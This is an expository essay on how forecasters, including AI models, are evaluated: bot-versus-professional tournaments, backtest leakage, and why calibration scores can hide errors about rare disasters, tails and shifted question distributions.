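Metaculus avoids using an old human baseline by running its FutureEval tournaments with people and AI systems in the same season. In spring 2026, ten professional forecasters and a team of the ten best bots answered the same 99 questions, which resolved between January and May. *FutureEval Spring Results* (2026) lists examples, including how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter and whether OpenAI would file to go public before 15 March. Other questions covered politics, health, science and sport. Questions like these are about what will happen, not what would happen if somebody took a particular action.

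Metaculus chose the bot team by its performance on other questions, so luck on the questions shared with the professionals could not get a bot onto the team. It also hid the professionals' forecasts from the bots. The professionals had three days for each question and could discuss it, while the bots answered in the last hour and a half, when slightly more news was available.

For a yes-or-no question, the score is 100 × ln(bot team's probability / professionals' probability), where both probabilities are for the outcome that occurred. Zero means the two teams did equally well, and a negative score means the professionals did better.

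| Season | Bot team's average score against professionals |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The bots would score −20 if they gave 41% to something that happened and the professionals gave it 50%. They would score −1.25 if they gave it 49.4%. The gap in spring was not statistically significant, with a 95% interval from −4.87 to 2.37. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a p-value of 0.935 for the summer season, so the two teams were about as close as a tournament of this size can measure.

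Individual professionals still had an advantage over individual bots, but it shrank from nine of the top ten places in spring to six in summer. Adding more bots to a team helped only up to a point, since a team of all 274 summer bots scored −12.08.

In spring the professionals did better on 64% of the questions, but many of the bots' wins were larger. This could happen if the professionals gave more extreme probabilities, which improve a score slightly when they are right and hurt it badly when they are wrong. The average score can't show whether such probabilities were justified, and 99 questions are too few for a useful check of calibration.

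#### The Metaculus Cup

People and AI systems also compete directly in the Metaculus Cup, which has about fifty questions a season. In spring 2026, people took the top two places and a system from the company Preseen came third, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (2026). AFP's *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (October 2026) reports that AI systems took the top two places in the summer Cup, which ended in September, the first time an AI had won.

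These victories are weaker evidence than the FutureEval comparison. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026), who works with Preseen, says such results are more like exhibitions than stringent head-to-head contests. Rankings also depend on how many questions each entrant answers. A bot that Metaculus ran with Claude Sonnet 4.5 came 33rd of 1,130 in the spring Cup, in the top 3%. But *AI forecasting in 2026* adds that it was also 33rd among the 54 entrants who forecast more than three quarters of the questions, which put it in the lower half of the serious competitors.

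Contests with few questions can also reward gambling. Paleka and colleagues describe a forecaster in 2024 who answers many questions about American policy in 2025. An honest forecaster averages over both possible winners of the presidential election. A forecaster who treats one candidate's victory as certain scores badly half the time, but otherwise scores much better than the honest one. The winner of such a contest is therefore likely to be an overconfident forecaster who happened to guess right.

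### What do tests that report calibration separately find?

Prophet Arena measures accuracy and calibration on the same forecasts. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (Yang, Mahns and colleagues, 2025) uses it to test models on 1,367 events from the prediction market Kalshi that resolved before 11 October 2025. Every model received the same news summaries and market prices. The paper excludes forecasts made in the last three hours before an event resolved, when access to live news matters more than reasoning.

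| Forecaster | Brier score | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.184 | 0.042 |
| Market price | 0.187 | 0.069 |
| Grok 4 | 0.189 | 0.043 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.194 | 0.041 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.197 | 0.067 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.219 | 0.060 |

The accuracy and calibration rankings differ. Llama 4 Scout was much less accurate than the market but slightly better calibrated, and Claude Sonnet 4 was the best calibrated of the six but was not among the three most accurate.

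Sport accounted for 76% of the events and politics for only 7%. Yang and colleagues found similar patterns after reweighting the categories, but reweighting can't make up for having so few political questions.

The number of separate tests is also smaller than it looks, because the 72,136 yes-or-no questions came from 1,367 events and many depend on each other, such as whether each team in a league will win the championship. Paleka and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with a papal election in which a forecaster gives five front-runners a 10% chance each. If one of them becomes pope, 20% of those forecasts come true, and if an outsider wins, none do. The observed frequency can't be 10% even if every probability was right, so it would take many elections to show whether the forecaster was calibrated.

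#### Forecasting from the past

In a live test, researchers have to wait for events to resolve. They can get results at once by *backtesting*, which means asking a model about past events while limiting it to information from before they happened. Paleka and colleagues found that the answers leak to the model in several ways.

A model can sometimes deduce the answer from the fact that a question is in the test. Suppose that in 2025 a tester used a resolved question about whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so a model that knew the test was taking place in 2025 could deduce that the answer was no, because a yes could not have been known yet. At least 3.8% of the questions in one published set and 10% in another had resolved early in this way, so they could be answered without forecasting.

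Search engines also leak later information, because their ranking of old pages reflects what people have learned since. When Paleka and colleagues searched for "wuhan" and limited the results to pages from before December 2018, the results prominently featured the city's virology institute, which became famous during the pandemic. Models can also contain information about events after their official training cutoff.

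FABench, a backtest published in October 2026, is meant to close these gaps. Wang, Wang and Deng (2026), in *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows*, asked 287 questions as of 1 July 2026, on subjects from finance and health to weather and politics. One question was whether British economic growth in the second quarter would exceed the 0.6% initially reported for the first. Official statistics settled it on 13 August. The questions therefore look only weeks or a few months ahead.

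The models could search an archive of pages captured before 1 July, and also the live web through a filter. The filter was a language model that judged whether each page was public before that date, without seeing the question or the answer. It withheld 16% of pages. Searching the archive alone, which can't contain later news, produced about four fifths of the improvement that came from searching both, so leaks through the web can't explain most of the improvement. The questions themselves are still a weakness, because some were written when their outcomes were already visible.

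The most accurate model was GPT-6 Astra. Its index of 58.4 corresponds to a Brier score of 0.173, compared with 0.181 for Claude Opus 5.5 and 0.25 for always answering 50%. The two models differed much more in calibration, with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.058 for GPT-6 Astra and 0.110 for Claude Opus 5.5. With 287 questions in ten groups, luck alone would give a perfectly calibrated forecaster an ECE of roughly 0.05. GPT-6 Astra's result is compatible with perfect calibration, but Claude Opus 5.5's ECE is about twice what luck would explain.

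Access to information improved accuracy for all eight models that could search, and calibration for seven of them. Calibration worsened for the eighth, Qwen3.6-35B, whose expected calibration error (ECE) rose from 0.125 to 0.139. Two other models were specially trained to give calibrated probabilities but answered without searching, and they were about as accurate as always saying 50%.

On a small set of 54 questions that also had a price on Polymarket, the six leading models scored between 1.8 index points below the market and 2.7 above it when they could search. Every model had trailed the market without search. Wang and colleagues excluded pages from known prediction-market sites so that the models couldn't look up the price.

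They also point out that on 76 questions, about a quarter of the total, the models did worse on average than a constant forecast of 50%, with or without search. This is less bad than it sounds, because a single forecast scores worse than 50% whenever it falls on the wrong side of 50%, and even a perfectly calibrated forecaster who always says 75% or 25% will be on the wrong side a quarter of the time.

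The reasons for some of these misses are more worrying than their number. Models sometimes gave more weight to a specific rumour than to a newer official statement, or applied a correct fact about one case to a different one. They also repeated their sources' mistakes. When every published box-office forecast overestimated a film's opening, searching led the models to the same wrong answer, and they gave the few dissenting forecasts a low probability.

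## How can good overall calibration hide errors about rare disasters?

A calibration score averages over every question in a test, and usually few of those questions are about disasters. Suppose a predictor has made 10,000 forecasts, all now resolved. It gave a 1% chance to each of 100 disasters, such as a dam bursting within the year, and ten of them happened. It also gave 1% to each of 1,900 ordinary events, such as a singer cancelling a concert, and 19 of those, or 1%, happened. Its other 8,000 forecasts are calibrated too.

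### How does a tenfold error disappear?

A tester who groups the forecasts by probability puts all 2,000 forecasts of 1% together. The last column of the table shows what the tester would see if the ordinary events happened slightly less often.

| Forecasts of 1% | Number | Events expected | Events that happened | Events if ordinary ones are rarer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disasters | 100 | 1 | 10 | 10 |
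| Ordinary events | 1,900 | 19 | 19 | 10 |
| Whole group | 2,000 | 20 | 29 | 20 |
| Observed frequency | | 1% | 1.45% | 1% |

With 29 events, the group is off by 0.45 percentage points. It contains a fifth of all the forecasts, so the expected calibration error (ECE) rises by only 0.0009. On a test of this size, a perfectly calibrated predictor would have an ECE of about 0.01 by chance. The Brier score, which hardly penalizes errors near zero, gets worse by less than 0.0001.

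This is *dilution*. Putting the disasters in a separate group would not fix it if the tester still averaged over groups, because an error of 9 percentage points on 1% of the forecasts also adds only 0.0009 to the average error. The tester has to look at the disaster group's result separately.

In the last column, the predictor slightly overestimates the probability of 1,900 ordinary events and badly underestimates that of 100 disasters. These errors cancel, so the group as a whole looks perfectly calibrated. Routine recalibration can cause this. If someone replaces every 1% forecast with the observed 1.45%, as Foster and Hart's method would, the group's error falls to zero, but the forecasts for ordinary events become too high and those for disasters are still too low by a factor of about seven.

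The error is obvious when the tester looks at the disasters separately. If each of the 100 disasters really had an independent 1% chance, ten or more would happen in fewer than one in ten million such records. Under the same assumption, 29 or more events among all 2,000 questions would happen about one time in thirty. But the tester has to think of separating the disasters, and there have to be enough of them. With only 20, there is a 12% chance that none happens, even though each has a true probability of 10%.

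### How many uneventful cases show that a risk is small?

Many records of rare events contain no events. For example, surgeons may report that an operation has never gone disastrously wrong. For such cases, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommend a simple formula. If nothing has gone wrong in n cases, and n is more than 30, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for the risk is 3/n.

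The formula follows from the chance of seeing no disasters in n cases. If each case independently has a risk p, that chance is (1−p)<sup>n</sup>, or roughly e<sup>−pn</sup>, which falls to 5% when pn is about 3. A hundred uneventful cases are therefore compatible with a risk of 3%. Showing that a risk is below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 uneventful cases, or 82 years at one case a day.

It takes fewer cases to expose a serious underestimate, but some of the events have to happen first. If a forecaster puts a risk at 1 in 10,000 when it is really 1 in 1,000, there is an 80% chance of at least two events in 3,000 cases. If the forecaster were right, that chance would be only 4%.

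Drug regulators use the same rule for side effects that never appeared in trials. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, the rule also applies to subgroups, where the limit is much weaker. If none of the 3,000 patients in a trial had a certain side effect, the limit is 1 in 1,000, but if only 300 of them were over 75, the limit for that age group is 1 in 100. The rule can also make an unobserved side effect look more common than it is, because 3/n is an upper limit, not an estimate.

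*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* (2022) warns that using such limits in further calculations to be conservative can backfire. Someone who treated the 3% limit as the actual risk of a new operation would reject it in favour of an old one with a known risk of 2%, even if the new one was probably safer. The paper recommends a prior that includes everything known about the risk, because priors meant to express ignorance can disagree. After 100 uneventful cases, for example, two standard priors of this kind give risks of about 1% and 0.5%. The estimated risk of a rare disaster can therefore depend heavily on the prior, and the uneventful record does little to test whether the prior was right.

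The formula doesn't work for a disaster that would end the record, because it depends on a high risk probably having left a visible event, and no surviving record can contain such a disaster.

### Why not score only the disasters that happened?

Since disasters are so informative, it seems natural to wait for one and ask who saw it coming. An Italian court did something like this after the L'Aquila earthquake of 2009, which killed 309 people. In 2012 it convicted six scientists and an official of manslaughter for not warning the public. (Italy's Supreme Court acquitted the scientists in 2015.)

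Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015), in *Forecaster's Dilemma*, show how such a test favors worse forecasters. They simulated 10,000 outcomes, each the sum of a part that a skilled forecaster can know and a larger part that nobody can. The perfect forecaster knows the first part. A second forecaster knows only the long-run distribution of outcomes. The "extremist" knows as much as the perfect forecaster but always adds 2.5 to the forecast, which is two and a half times the standard deviation of the outcomes. Lower numbers are better.

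| Forecaster | Squared error, all outcomes | Squared error, highest 5% | Log loss, all outcomes | Log loss, highest 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0.67 | 2.12 | 1.22 | 2.30 |
| Long-run distribution | 0.99 | 4.30 | 1.42 | 3.03 |
| Extremist | 6.96 | 1.61 | 5.90 | 1.88 |

The extremist is by far the worst forecaster overall but the best on the highest outcomes. Extreme outcomes are partly due to bad luck, which even the perfect forecaster cannot foresee. When the outcome is 2, the perfect forecaster's estimate averages 0.67 and looks much too low. The extremist's estimate averages 3.17, which is slightly closer.

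The same thing happens with yes-or-no forecasts. On the hundred disaster questions, an honest expert gives 10% each time and an alarmist gives 100%. On the ten disasters that happened, the alarmist has a perfect Brier score of 0 and the expert has 0.81. On all hundred questions, the alarmist has 0.90 and the expert 0.09.

The log score and the Brier score are both proper, but scoring only some outcomes makes them improper. If a tester multiplies a proper score by a weight that depends on the outcome, a forecaster does best by multiplying the real probabilities by that weight. If only disasters count, the forecaster does best by forecasting a disaster as certain. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) gives the example of a shopkeeper who checks the demand forecast only when strawberries run out by noon. A forecaster who knows this will exaggerate demand, since nobody checks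 the forecast on ordinary days.

Lerch and colleagues found the effect in real forecasts too. They compared four statistical models of US economic growth and inflation from 1985 to 2011. A model whose parameters could change over time did best when scored on all quarters. When they scored only quarters with very low growth, a simpler model with fixed parameters looked better. When they scored only quarters with high inflation, all four models appeared to predict inflation better a year ahead than in the current quarter, which makes no sense.

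Testers can avoid the dilemma by choosing cases according to what was known when the forecast was made. The hundred disaster questions are a legitimate group because anyone can tell that a question is about a dam bursting before the outcome is known.

### Can a score concentrate on extremes?

For forecasts of a quantity, such as rainfall, a tester can weight thresholds instead of outcomes. The *continuous ranked probability score* turns the forecast into a yes-or-no forecast for every possible threshold and adds up the Brier scores. A weighted version counts only high thresholds, such as 50 mm and above. Dry days still matter, because a forecaster who gave a flood a high probability scores worse on those days. In Lerch and colleagues' simulation, the weighted score restored the correct ranking of the forecasters: 0.018 for the perfect forecaster, 0.019 for the one who knew only the long-run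 distribution and 0.575 for the extremist.

A weighted score remains proper, but it adds no information about events that never happened. If no outcome in the sample passes the threshold, the forecaster who gave the lowest probability of passing it gets the best score. Lerch and colleagues drew samples of 100 outcomes from a distribution in which extreme values are fairly common, then compared two forecasts that both understated the extremes, one more than the other. As they raised the threshold, statistical tests based on each of three weighted scores favored the better forecast less often. With two of those scores, the tests also favored the worse forecast more often.

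Brehmer and Strokorb (2019) prove a more general limit in *Why scoring functions cannot assess tail properties*. Whichever proper scoring rule the tester uses, two forecasts can have almost the same expected score but very different tails, the parts of their distributions that cover the most extreme values.

For example, suppose there are two forecasts of a company's yearly loss in millions of dollars. In the first, the average loss is 1 and the chance of exceeding x is e<sup>−x</sup>, so a loss above 30 has a chance of about one in ten trillion. The second is the same, except that it gives a 1-in-10,000 chance that the loss comes from a distribution with a much heavier tail, where the chance of exceeding x is 1/x² for any x above 1. This makes a loss above 30 more than a million times more likely, at about one in nine million. If the second forecast is correct, the first's continuous ranked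 probability score is worse on average by about 0.000000003, on a total of about 0.5. The score is strictly proper, so it favours the correct forecast on average, but no realistic number of forecasts would reveal such a small difference.

Asking directly about the tail does not help. Suppose an insurer asks for the largest possible loss, and losses never exceed $10 million. A good scoring rule would reward the answer "$10 million". Adding a one-in-a-billion chance of losing $100 million makes "$100 million" the correct answer, but it hardly changes the expected score of either answer, so the rule still rewards "$10 million". *Distributional Regression with Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) similarly warns that, for a recent type of machine-learning model, small differences in expected scores need not mean similar tails.

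Allen, Koh and colleagues (2024), in *Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts*, therefore propose two separate checks on outcomes above a high threshold, such as 50 mm of rain in a day. The *occurrence* check compares the number of days above 50 mm with the number the forecasts implied. The *severity* check takes only those days and compares how far the rain exceeded 50 mm with what each forecast implied for a day above that threshold. If the forecasts are right, a tenth of these days should fall in the most extreme tenth of the forecast distribution above 50 mm, and likewise for other fractions. The severity check selects days by their outcomes, but the occurrence check uses every day and would catch a forecaster who constantly predicted floods.

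A forecaster can pass the check on severity and fail the one on occurrence, or the reverse. Someone who doubles the correct probability of every amount of rain above 50 mm overstates how often such rain occurs but gets its severity right. An insurer can make the opposite error if it predicts the right number of large claims but mixes up which customers are risky. The largest claims then come mostly from risky customers it considers ordinary, so they are much bigger than it forecast.

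Standard calibration checks can miss errors about rare disasters. Allen and colleagues discuss a forecaster who is too high half the time and too low the other half, so the errors cancel and the forecasts pass a standard test. *Enforcing tail calibration when training probabilistic forecast models* (2025) proposes adding a penalty for tail miscalibration to the score used in training. Training then accounts for the tail, but only as far as the training data contain extreme outcomes.

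### Can a predictor be calibrated in every subgroup?

A tester who suspects that the predictor underestimates disasters can check its disaster forecasts separately. But the errors might instead be in forecasts about dams in earthquake zones or banks that have grown quickly, and nobody can list every possible group by hand. *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues, 2017) introduced a method that checks a very large collection of subgroups at once.

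Hébert-Johnson and colleagues were concerned with fairness. A bank could give every member of a disadvantaged community the same low probability of repaying a loan, equal to the community's average. Its forecasts would be calibrated for the community as a whole but unfair to the members who were likely to repay. The researchers call a predictor *multicalibrated* if it is calibrated, within a tolerance α, in every subgroup on a chosen list. The subgroups may overlap, and the list can include every group that a simple computation could pick out from the available data, such as all groups defined by a combination of four attributes.

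Their algorithm starts with any predictor and looks for a subgroup in which the forecasts of some value, such as 1%, differ from the observed frequency by more than the tolerance. It corrects those forecasts and searches again. In the example, it would find the disasters among the forecasts of 1% and raise their forecasts to about 10%. If the ordinary events had happened only 10 times in 1,900, it would also lower their forecasts to about 0.5%, provided the tolerance was small enough. Correcting one subgroup can create errors in another that overlaps with it, so the algorithm may have to correct the same forecasts several times. It eventually stops, because each correction brings the forecasts closer to the real probabilities, as measured by squared error. For the same reason, multicalibration hardly reduces overall accuracy.

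The subgroups must be recognizable in advance, because grouping forecasts by their outcomes would bring back the forecaster's dilemma. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues imagine a forecaster who gives a city an 80% chance of rain on each of ten days, and it rains on eight of them. The mayor complains that the forecaster was far too pessimistic about the sunny days, which is unreasonable because nobody could have known in advance which days would be sunny.

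The main difficulty with rare disasters is that the algorithm learns only from resolved outcomes inside each subgroup. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues acknowledge that if a bank has made few loans to a community, the data may be too sparse for multicalibration to guarantee anything useful. Their guarantee requires a number of examples proportional to 1/γ<sup>1.5</sup>, where γ is the smallest subgroup's share of the population. If that subgroup makes up one case in 10,000 instead of one in 100, the guarantee requires a thousand times as many examples.

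With a tolerance of one percentage point, a predictor can put a risk at 0.01% when it is really 1% and still count as multicalibrated. Reducing the tolerance to a tenth of a point multiplies the number of examples the proof needs by more than 300,000, though fewer may be enough in practice. The formal definition also allows errors on a small fraction of each subgroup, to cover forecast values that occur too rarely to check. A few unusual disaster forecasts could fall within that allowance.

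### Does it matter how bad the disaster is?

Even if the predictor correctly gave each disaster 10%, its forecasts would not distinguish a burst dam that floods a few fields from one that destroys a town. The former trader Nassim Nicholas Taleb considers this a fundamental flaw in judging forecasters by yes-or-no questions. In *On the Statistical Differences between Binary Forecasts and Real World Payoffs* (2019), he describes a trader who predicts that the market will go up but bets that it will go down. This makes sense if, for example, there is a 90% chance of a 1% rise and a 10% chance of a 20% fall, because the market will probably rise but a bet on a fall makes money on average.

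Taleb compares two ways of calculating the expected loss from events above a threshold. The correct way weights each possible loss above the threshold by its probability. The shortcut multiplies the threshold by the probability of exceeding it. Suppose a forecaster correctly gives a 1% chance to a loss of more than $10 million. The shortcut gives an expected loss of $100,000. If losses follow a normal distribution centred on zero, the correct figure is about $115,000, so the shortcut is only slightly too low.

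Many losses, including those from wars and earthquakes, have much heavier tails. Taleb uses the Pareto distribution, in which the chance of exceeding K is proportional to K<sup>−α</sup>. The correct expected loss is then α/(α−1) times the shortcut's figure. If α is about 1.16, the value for the pattern in which 20% of people own 80% of the land, the correct expected loss is about $725,000. Someone who relied on the shortcut would underestimate the expected loss by a factor of about seven, even though the forecaster's probability was exactly right.

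A forecasting record also becomes reliable much sooner than a record of losses. One question can add at most 1 to a total Brier score, so the average settles fairly quickly. In a record of gains and losses, one disaster can outweigh all earlier gains. Taleb would rather judge people by a running total of gains and losses that stops for good if it falls below the level needed to survive. A Brier score has no such level, and a forecaster can continue after any mistake.

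Taleb goes too far when he concludes that being calibrated is "meaningless" for most businesses. The expected loss above a threshold is the probability of passing it multiplied by the average loss beyond it, so a predictor that gives 1% instead of 10% still understates the expected loss tenfold. Forecasters can also describe the size of a disaster with several yes-or-no questions, such as whether losses will exceed $10 million, $100 million or $1 billion. But fewer events pass each higher threshold, so the largest losses again have the least evidence.

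Philip Tetlock, who helped to lead the Good Judgment Project, accepts part of the criticism. In 2013 he and Taleb wrote in *On the Difference between Binary Prediction and True Exposure* that real exposures are usually open-ended and that yes-or-no questions capture them poorly. Taleb and others later called the superforecasting research a "masquerade". In *False Dichotomy Alert* (2022), Tetlock, Lu and Mellers reply that the research never aimed to measure extreme risks. The tournament's organizers chose questions to which experts gave probabilities between 10% and 90%, and which would resolve soon enough to give the forecasters feedback.

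The superforecasters' success in that tournament is therefore very weak evidence about their forecasts of 1% or 0.01%. Tetlock and colleagues write that there are sound statistical reasons to expect their methods to help less as events become rarer, with the benefit eventually approaching zero. They add that nobody knows how rare an event must be before the methods stop helping.

Their main counterargument is that precautions against extreme risks also depend on probabilities, even if nobody states them. Without some way to dismiss improbable stories, anyone who can imagine a catastrophe could veto genetically modified crops or a particle collider. They ask what a prudent US president would have done in the autumn of 2019 if warning signs had raised the probability of a pandemic in 2020 from 1% to 10%. The better forecast would have been valuable even without an estimate of how many people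 would die.

Tetlock and colleagues also illustrate how much forecasting skill can help, using hypothetical curves based roughly on the tournament results. To catch half of all real threats, superforecasters would raise false alarms in 16% of harmless cases and ordinary forecasters in 31%. To catch 99% of real threats, superforecasters would raise false alarms in 90% of harmless cases and ordinary forecasters in 96%. Where missing even one threat in a hundred is unacceptable, this much skill would therefore prevent few false alarms. The curves also assume events like those in the tournament, not rare ones.

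## Does calibration carry over to situations unlike the ones scored?

Forecasting records neglect other subjects besides rare disasters. Paleka and colleagues point out that questions on the prediction market Polymarket lean towards cryptocurrency prices and sport, while many on Manifold are personal, such as whether somebody will go to the gym that day. A predictor's *scored distribution*, the mix of questions on which it has been tested against outcomes, can be very different from its *deployment distribution*, the mix that people ask it in use.

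### Which changes can a good record survive?

Clara gave a 15% chance of rain on 80 days, and 12 of them were wet. Suppose 40 of those days were calm, with 2 wet, and 40 were windy, with 10 wet. If a windy autumn follows, it will rain on 25% of the days she gives 15%, even though windy days are no wetter than before. Only the mix of days has changed, which statisticians call *covariate shift*. If the climate changes so that half of all windy days are wet, the relation between wind and rain has changed too, and her old record is weak evidence about the new weather.

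While the regularities hold, a simple guarantee limits the damage. Divide the questions into types. Let s<sub>k</sub> be the share of type k among the scored questions, d<sub>k</sub> its share in use, and e<sub>k</sub> the predictor's average error on it. If no type is more than W times as common in use as in scoring, then

error in use = Σ d<sub>k</sub>e<sub>k</sub> ≤ W × Σ s<sub>k</sub>e<sub>k</sub> = W × error in scoring

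The error here has to be the distance between forecast and real probability within each type, not the calibration gap after pooling the types. Clara's pooled calibration error was zero when half of her 15% days were windy. Now all of them are windy, so W is 2, and doubling zero gives a limit of zero, yet her forecasts are ten points too low. Measured by type, her error was already ten points, because she was too high on calm days and too low on windy ones. Doubling that gives a limit of twenty points, and her new error of ten is within it.

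The guarantee is very weak for rare types of question. If a type makes up 1 in 1,000 scored questions, a predictor can have an average error of only 0.0005 over the whole record and still be off by 0.5 on that type. For example, it could give 10% for every question about engineered viruses when the right probability was 60%.

W also grows quickly on real question sets. Of the 6,402 ForecastBench questions in Paleka and colleagues' table, 297 concerned health and biology. For a predictor used only on such questions, W is about 22, so an average error of 2 percentage points guarantees only that the error in use is below about 43 points. Of those 297 questions, 215 were template questions based on Wikipedia pages. If the user's questions resemble only the other 82, W is about 78 and the limit exceeds 100 points, so it rules out no possible error.

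A tester who knows the deployment mix can reweight the scored questions to match it. But if only ten of 10,000 scored questions are of the type that matters, the result depends on how those ten happened to turn out. Multicalibration also needs resolved outcomes in each group. If nobody has ever scored a type of question, its share of the record is zero, so no W is large enough and the record puts no bound on the error.

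### Hypotheses that no record can separate

Suppose a predictor estimates the yearly risk of fire in warehouses with sprinklers. Under hypothesis A, the risk is 1% whatever the warehouse stores. Hypothesis B is the same, except that the risk is 30% for warehouses full of a new type of battery, which nobody has yet stored in bulk.

Both hypotheses give the same probability to every fire on record, so Bayes' rule multiplies their weights by the same number and leaves the ratio between them unchanged from the prior. A predictor that started with 90% on A and 10% on B will forecast a 3.9% risk for the first battery warehouse, while one that started with equal weights will forecast 15.5%. The two predictors have identical scores on all resolved questions under every scoring rule, and scoring a million more ordinary warehouses would not change that.

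One could prefer A because it is simpler, since B is A with an added exception. Some preference for simplicity is unavoidable. Without it nobody could extrapolate, because every regularity has a rival that matches it up to today and differs from it tomorrow. But what counts as simple depends on the vocabulary. The philosopher Nelson Goodman showed this in the 1950s with the invented colour "grue", which applies to things examined before a certain date if they are green and to other things if they are blue. Every emerald examined before that date is both green and grue. Someone who grew up with "grue" and its counterpart "bleen" would need to mention a date to define "green".

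Knowledge of causes often gives a better reason than simplicity for choosing between A and B. Sprinklers control most fires by cooling and wetting what burns. If the new battery, once overheated, keeps producing heat from its own chemistry, water may not stop it, and B looks less like an arbitrary exception. Spelling out the mechanism also makes B testable, because a laboratory can overheat a single cell under a sprinkler. A and B then disagree on at least one question that could be resolved today. Extrapolating from one cell to a full warehouse is reasonable to the extent that the same mechanism operates in both and nothing new happens at the larger scale. The second condition is often the doubtful one, since a test of one cell can't show a fire spreading from cell to cell.

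### How well has calibration carried over in experiments?

The standard early study, *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Nado and colleagues, 2019), trained networks to recognise objects in small photographs and then applied 80 distortions, such as blur, to the test images at five levels of intensity. The table shows the 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles of the expected calibration error (ECE) across the distortions.

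| Method | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.057 | 0.127 | 0.288 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.022 | 0.049 | 0.180 |
| Average of ten networks | 0.031 | 0.037 | 0.110 |

Temperature scaling adjusts all of a network's confidence levels by one factor, chosen to make them fit a set of ordinary images. Its lower-quartile error was the lowest of the three methods, but averaging ten separately trained networks worked much better when the distortions did more harm. A tester who had seen only the easier conditions could have chosen the wrong method. When Ovadia and colleagues scrambled some of the information about each user in a set of advertising data, the median error was slightly higher with temperature scaling than with no correction (0.113 against 0.097).

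Averaging helps because separately trained networks tend to disagree about unfamiliar images, which pulls the average away from certainty. Most of the benefit came with only five networks. But averaging doesn't help when the networks agree, and if all five have learned the equivalent of hypothesis A, they will agree about the battery warehouse too.

Recent work on language models is more mixed. In *CALIBER* (2026), models trained to state their confidence on mathematics problems also became better calibrated on science and trivia questions. *CHAIN* (2026) reports that its event-forecasting method remained better calibrated than the alternatives on four datasets unlike the ones used to develop it. These improvements show that some of what training teaches is general, but not that the remaining error is small. In *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning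 LLMs* (2026), the best method still had a calibration error of 0.08 when the language of the questions changed, compared with 0.14 for the models' raw probabilities. A variant that was very well calibrated on familiar data did worse than the raw probabilities when it was moved from one set of mathematics problems to another.

#### Harder questions

Questions can get harder or easier while the subject stays the same. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) tests a system that answers only when its confidence is above a threshold, chosen to keep the error rate below 10%. With a threshold set on easy questions, a Qwen model was wrong on 23% of the hard questions it answered. With a threshold set on hard questions, the system refused to answer even the easy ones, which avoids errors but doesn't help the user.

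#### Other topics

Li, Li and Cong (2026), in *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, gave six models 3,000 resolved Polymarket questions without letting them search for information. On the questions that resolved after June 2025, Claude Opus 4.1 and its successor Opus 4.6 had similar overall Brier scores, 0.183 and 0.192, but their scores on geopolitics were 0.102 and 0.229. Geopolitics was the older model's best topic and the newer one's worst. Only 34 of the questions were about geopolitics, so luck may explain much of the gap. Brier scores also don't separate miscalibration from other sources of error.

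*Future Is Unevenly Distributed* (Karkar and Chopra, 2025) measured calibration by topic. GPT-5's expected calibration error ranged from 0.09 on geopolitics to 0.26 on sport. But with only 25 questions per topic, even a perfectly calibrated forecaster would typically show an error of 0.15 to 0.2, depending on how many groups the forecasts are sorted into. Some of the figures are also hard to believe. GPT-4.1 reportedly answered 88% of the geopolitics questions correctly with a Brier score of 0.40, but a forecaster who is on the right side of 50% that often can't score worse than 0.34. The scoring may sometimes have treated confidence in a "no" as the probability of "yes". Better evidence would need hundreds of questions per topic.

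### What happens further into the future?

Distant questions are scarce in forecasting records for the obvious reason that people have to wait for the answers. One way round this is to forecast a simulated world. Lee, Merrill and colleagues (2026), in *ForecastBench-Sim*, ran strategy games, city simulations and epidemic models up to a certain point, gave language models a written report on the state of each world, and asked what would happen next. They then replayed each world 1,000 times from the same point with different random numbers. The share of replays in which an event happens is very nearly its real probability, the P* that nobody can observe outside a simulation. (The models saw only the report, so they could not be expected to match it exactly.)

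The models' forecasts were less accurate further into the future. In the strategy game FreeCiv, the average error of forecasts about quantities, such as the number of technologies discovered, more than doubled between 30 and 150 turns ahead. The models' upper estimates were also too low. Outcomes should exceed a forecaster's 75th percentile 25% of the time, but 150 turns ahead they exceeded the models' 75th percentile 56% of the time. Lee and colleagues found the same fault in forecasts of real measles cases in the United States from 1928 to 1962, where outcomes 20 weeks ahead exceeded the 75th percentile 82% of the time. *LEAP* (2026), which tests a forecasting method on real events, also finds that forecasting gets harder as the time to resolution lengthens.

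The models sometimes overestimated risks. In the city simulations, each model's average forecast was between 5% and 30% for events whose real probability averaged 1.5%. This is partly because Lee and colleagues chose events whose real probability was low, and a sensible forecaster who can't see that probability will tend to forecast too high on such a set.

#### When a trend breaks

A longer horizon also gives the regularities more time to change. An epidemic, for example, grows exponentially until too few people are left to infect or a government intervenes. Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026) found in *Is Capability a Liability?* that more capable models can forecast worse in such cases. On the measles data, models with higher scores on general benchmarks gave better forecasts two weeks ahead (rank correlation 0.64) but worse ones 20 weeks ahead (−0.41). The more capable models detected the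 growth and extrapolated it further. In artificial series where linear growth ended in the same way, the more capable models still gave better forecasts.

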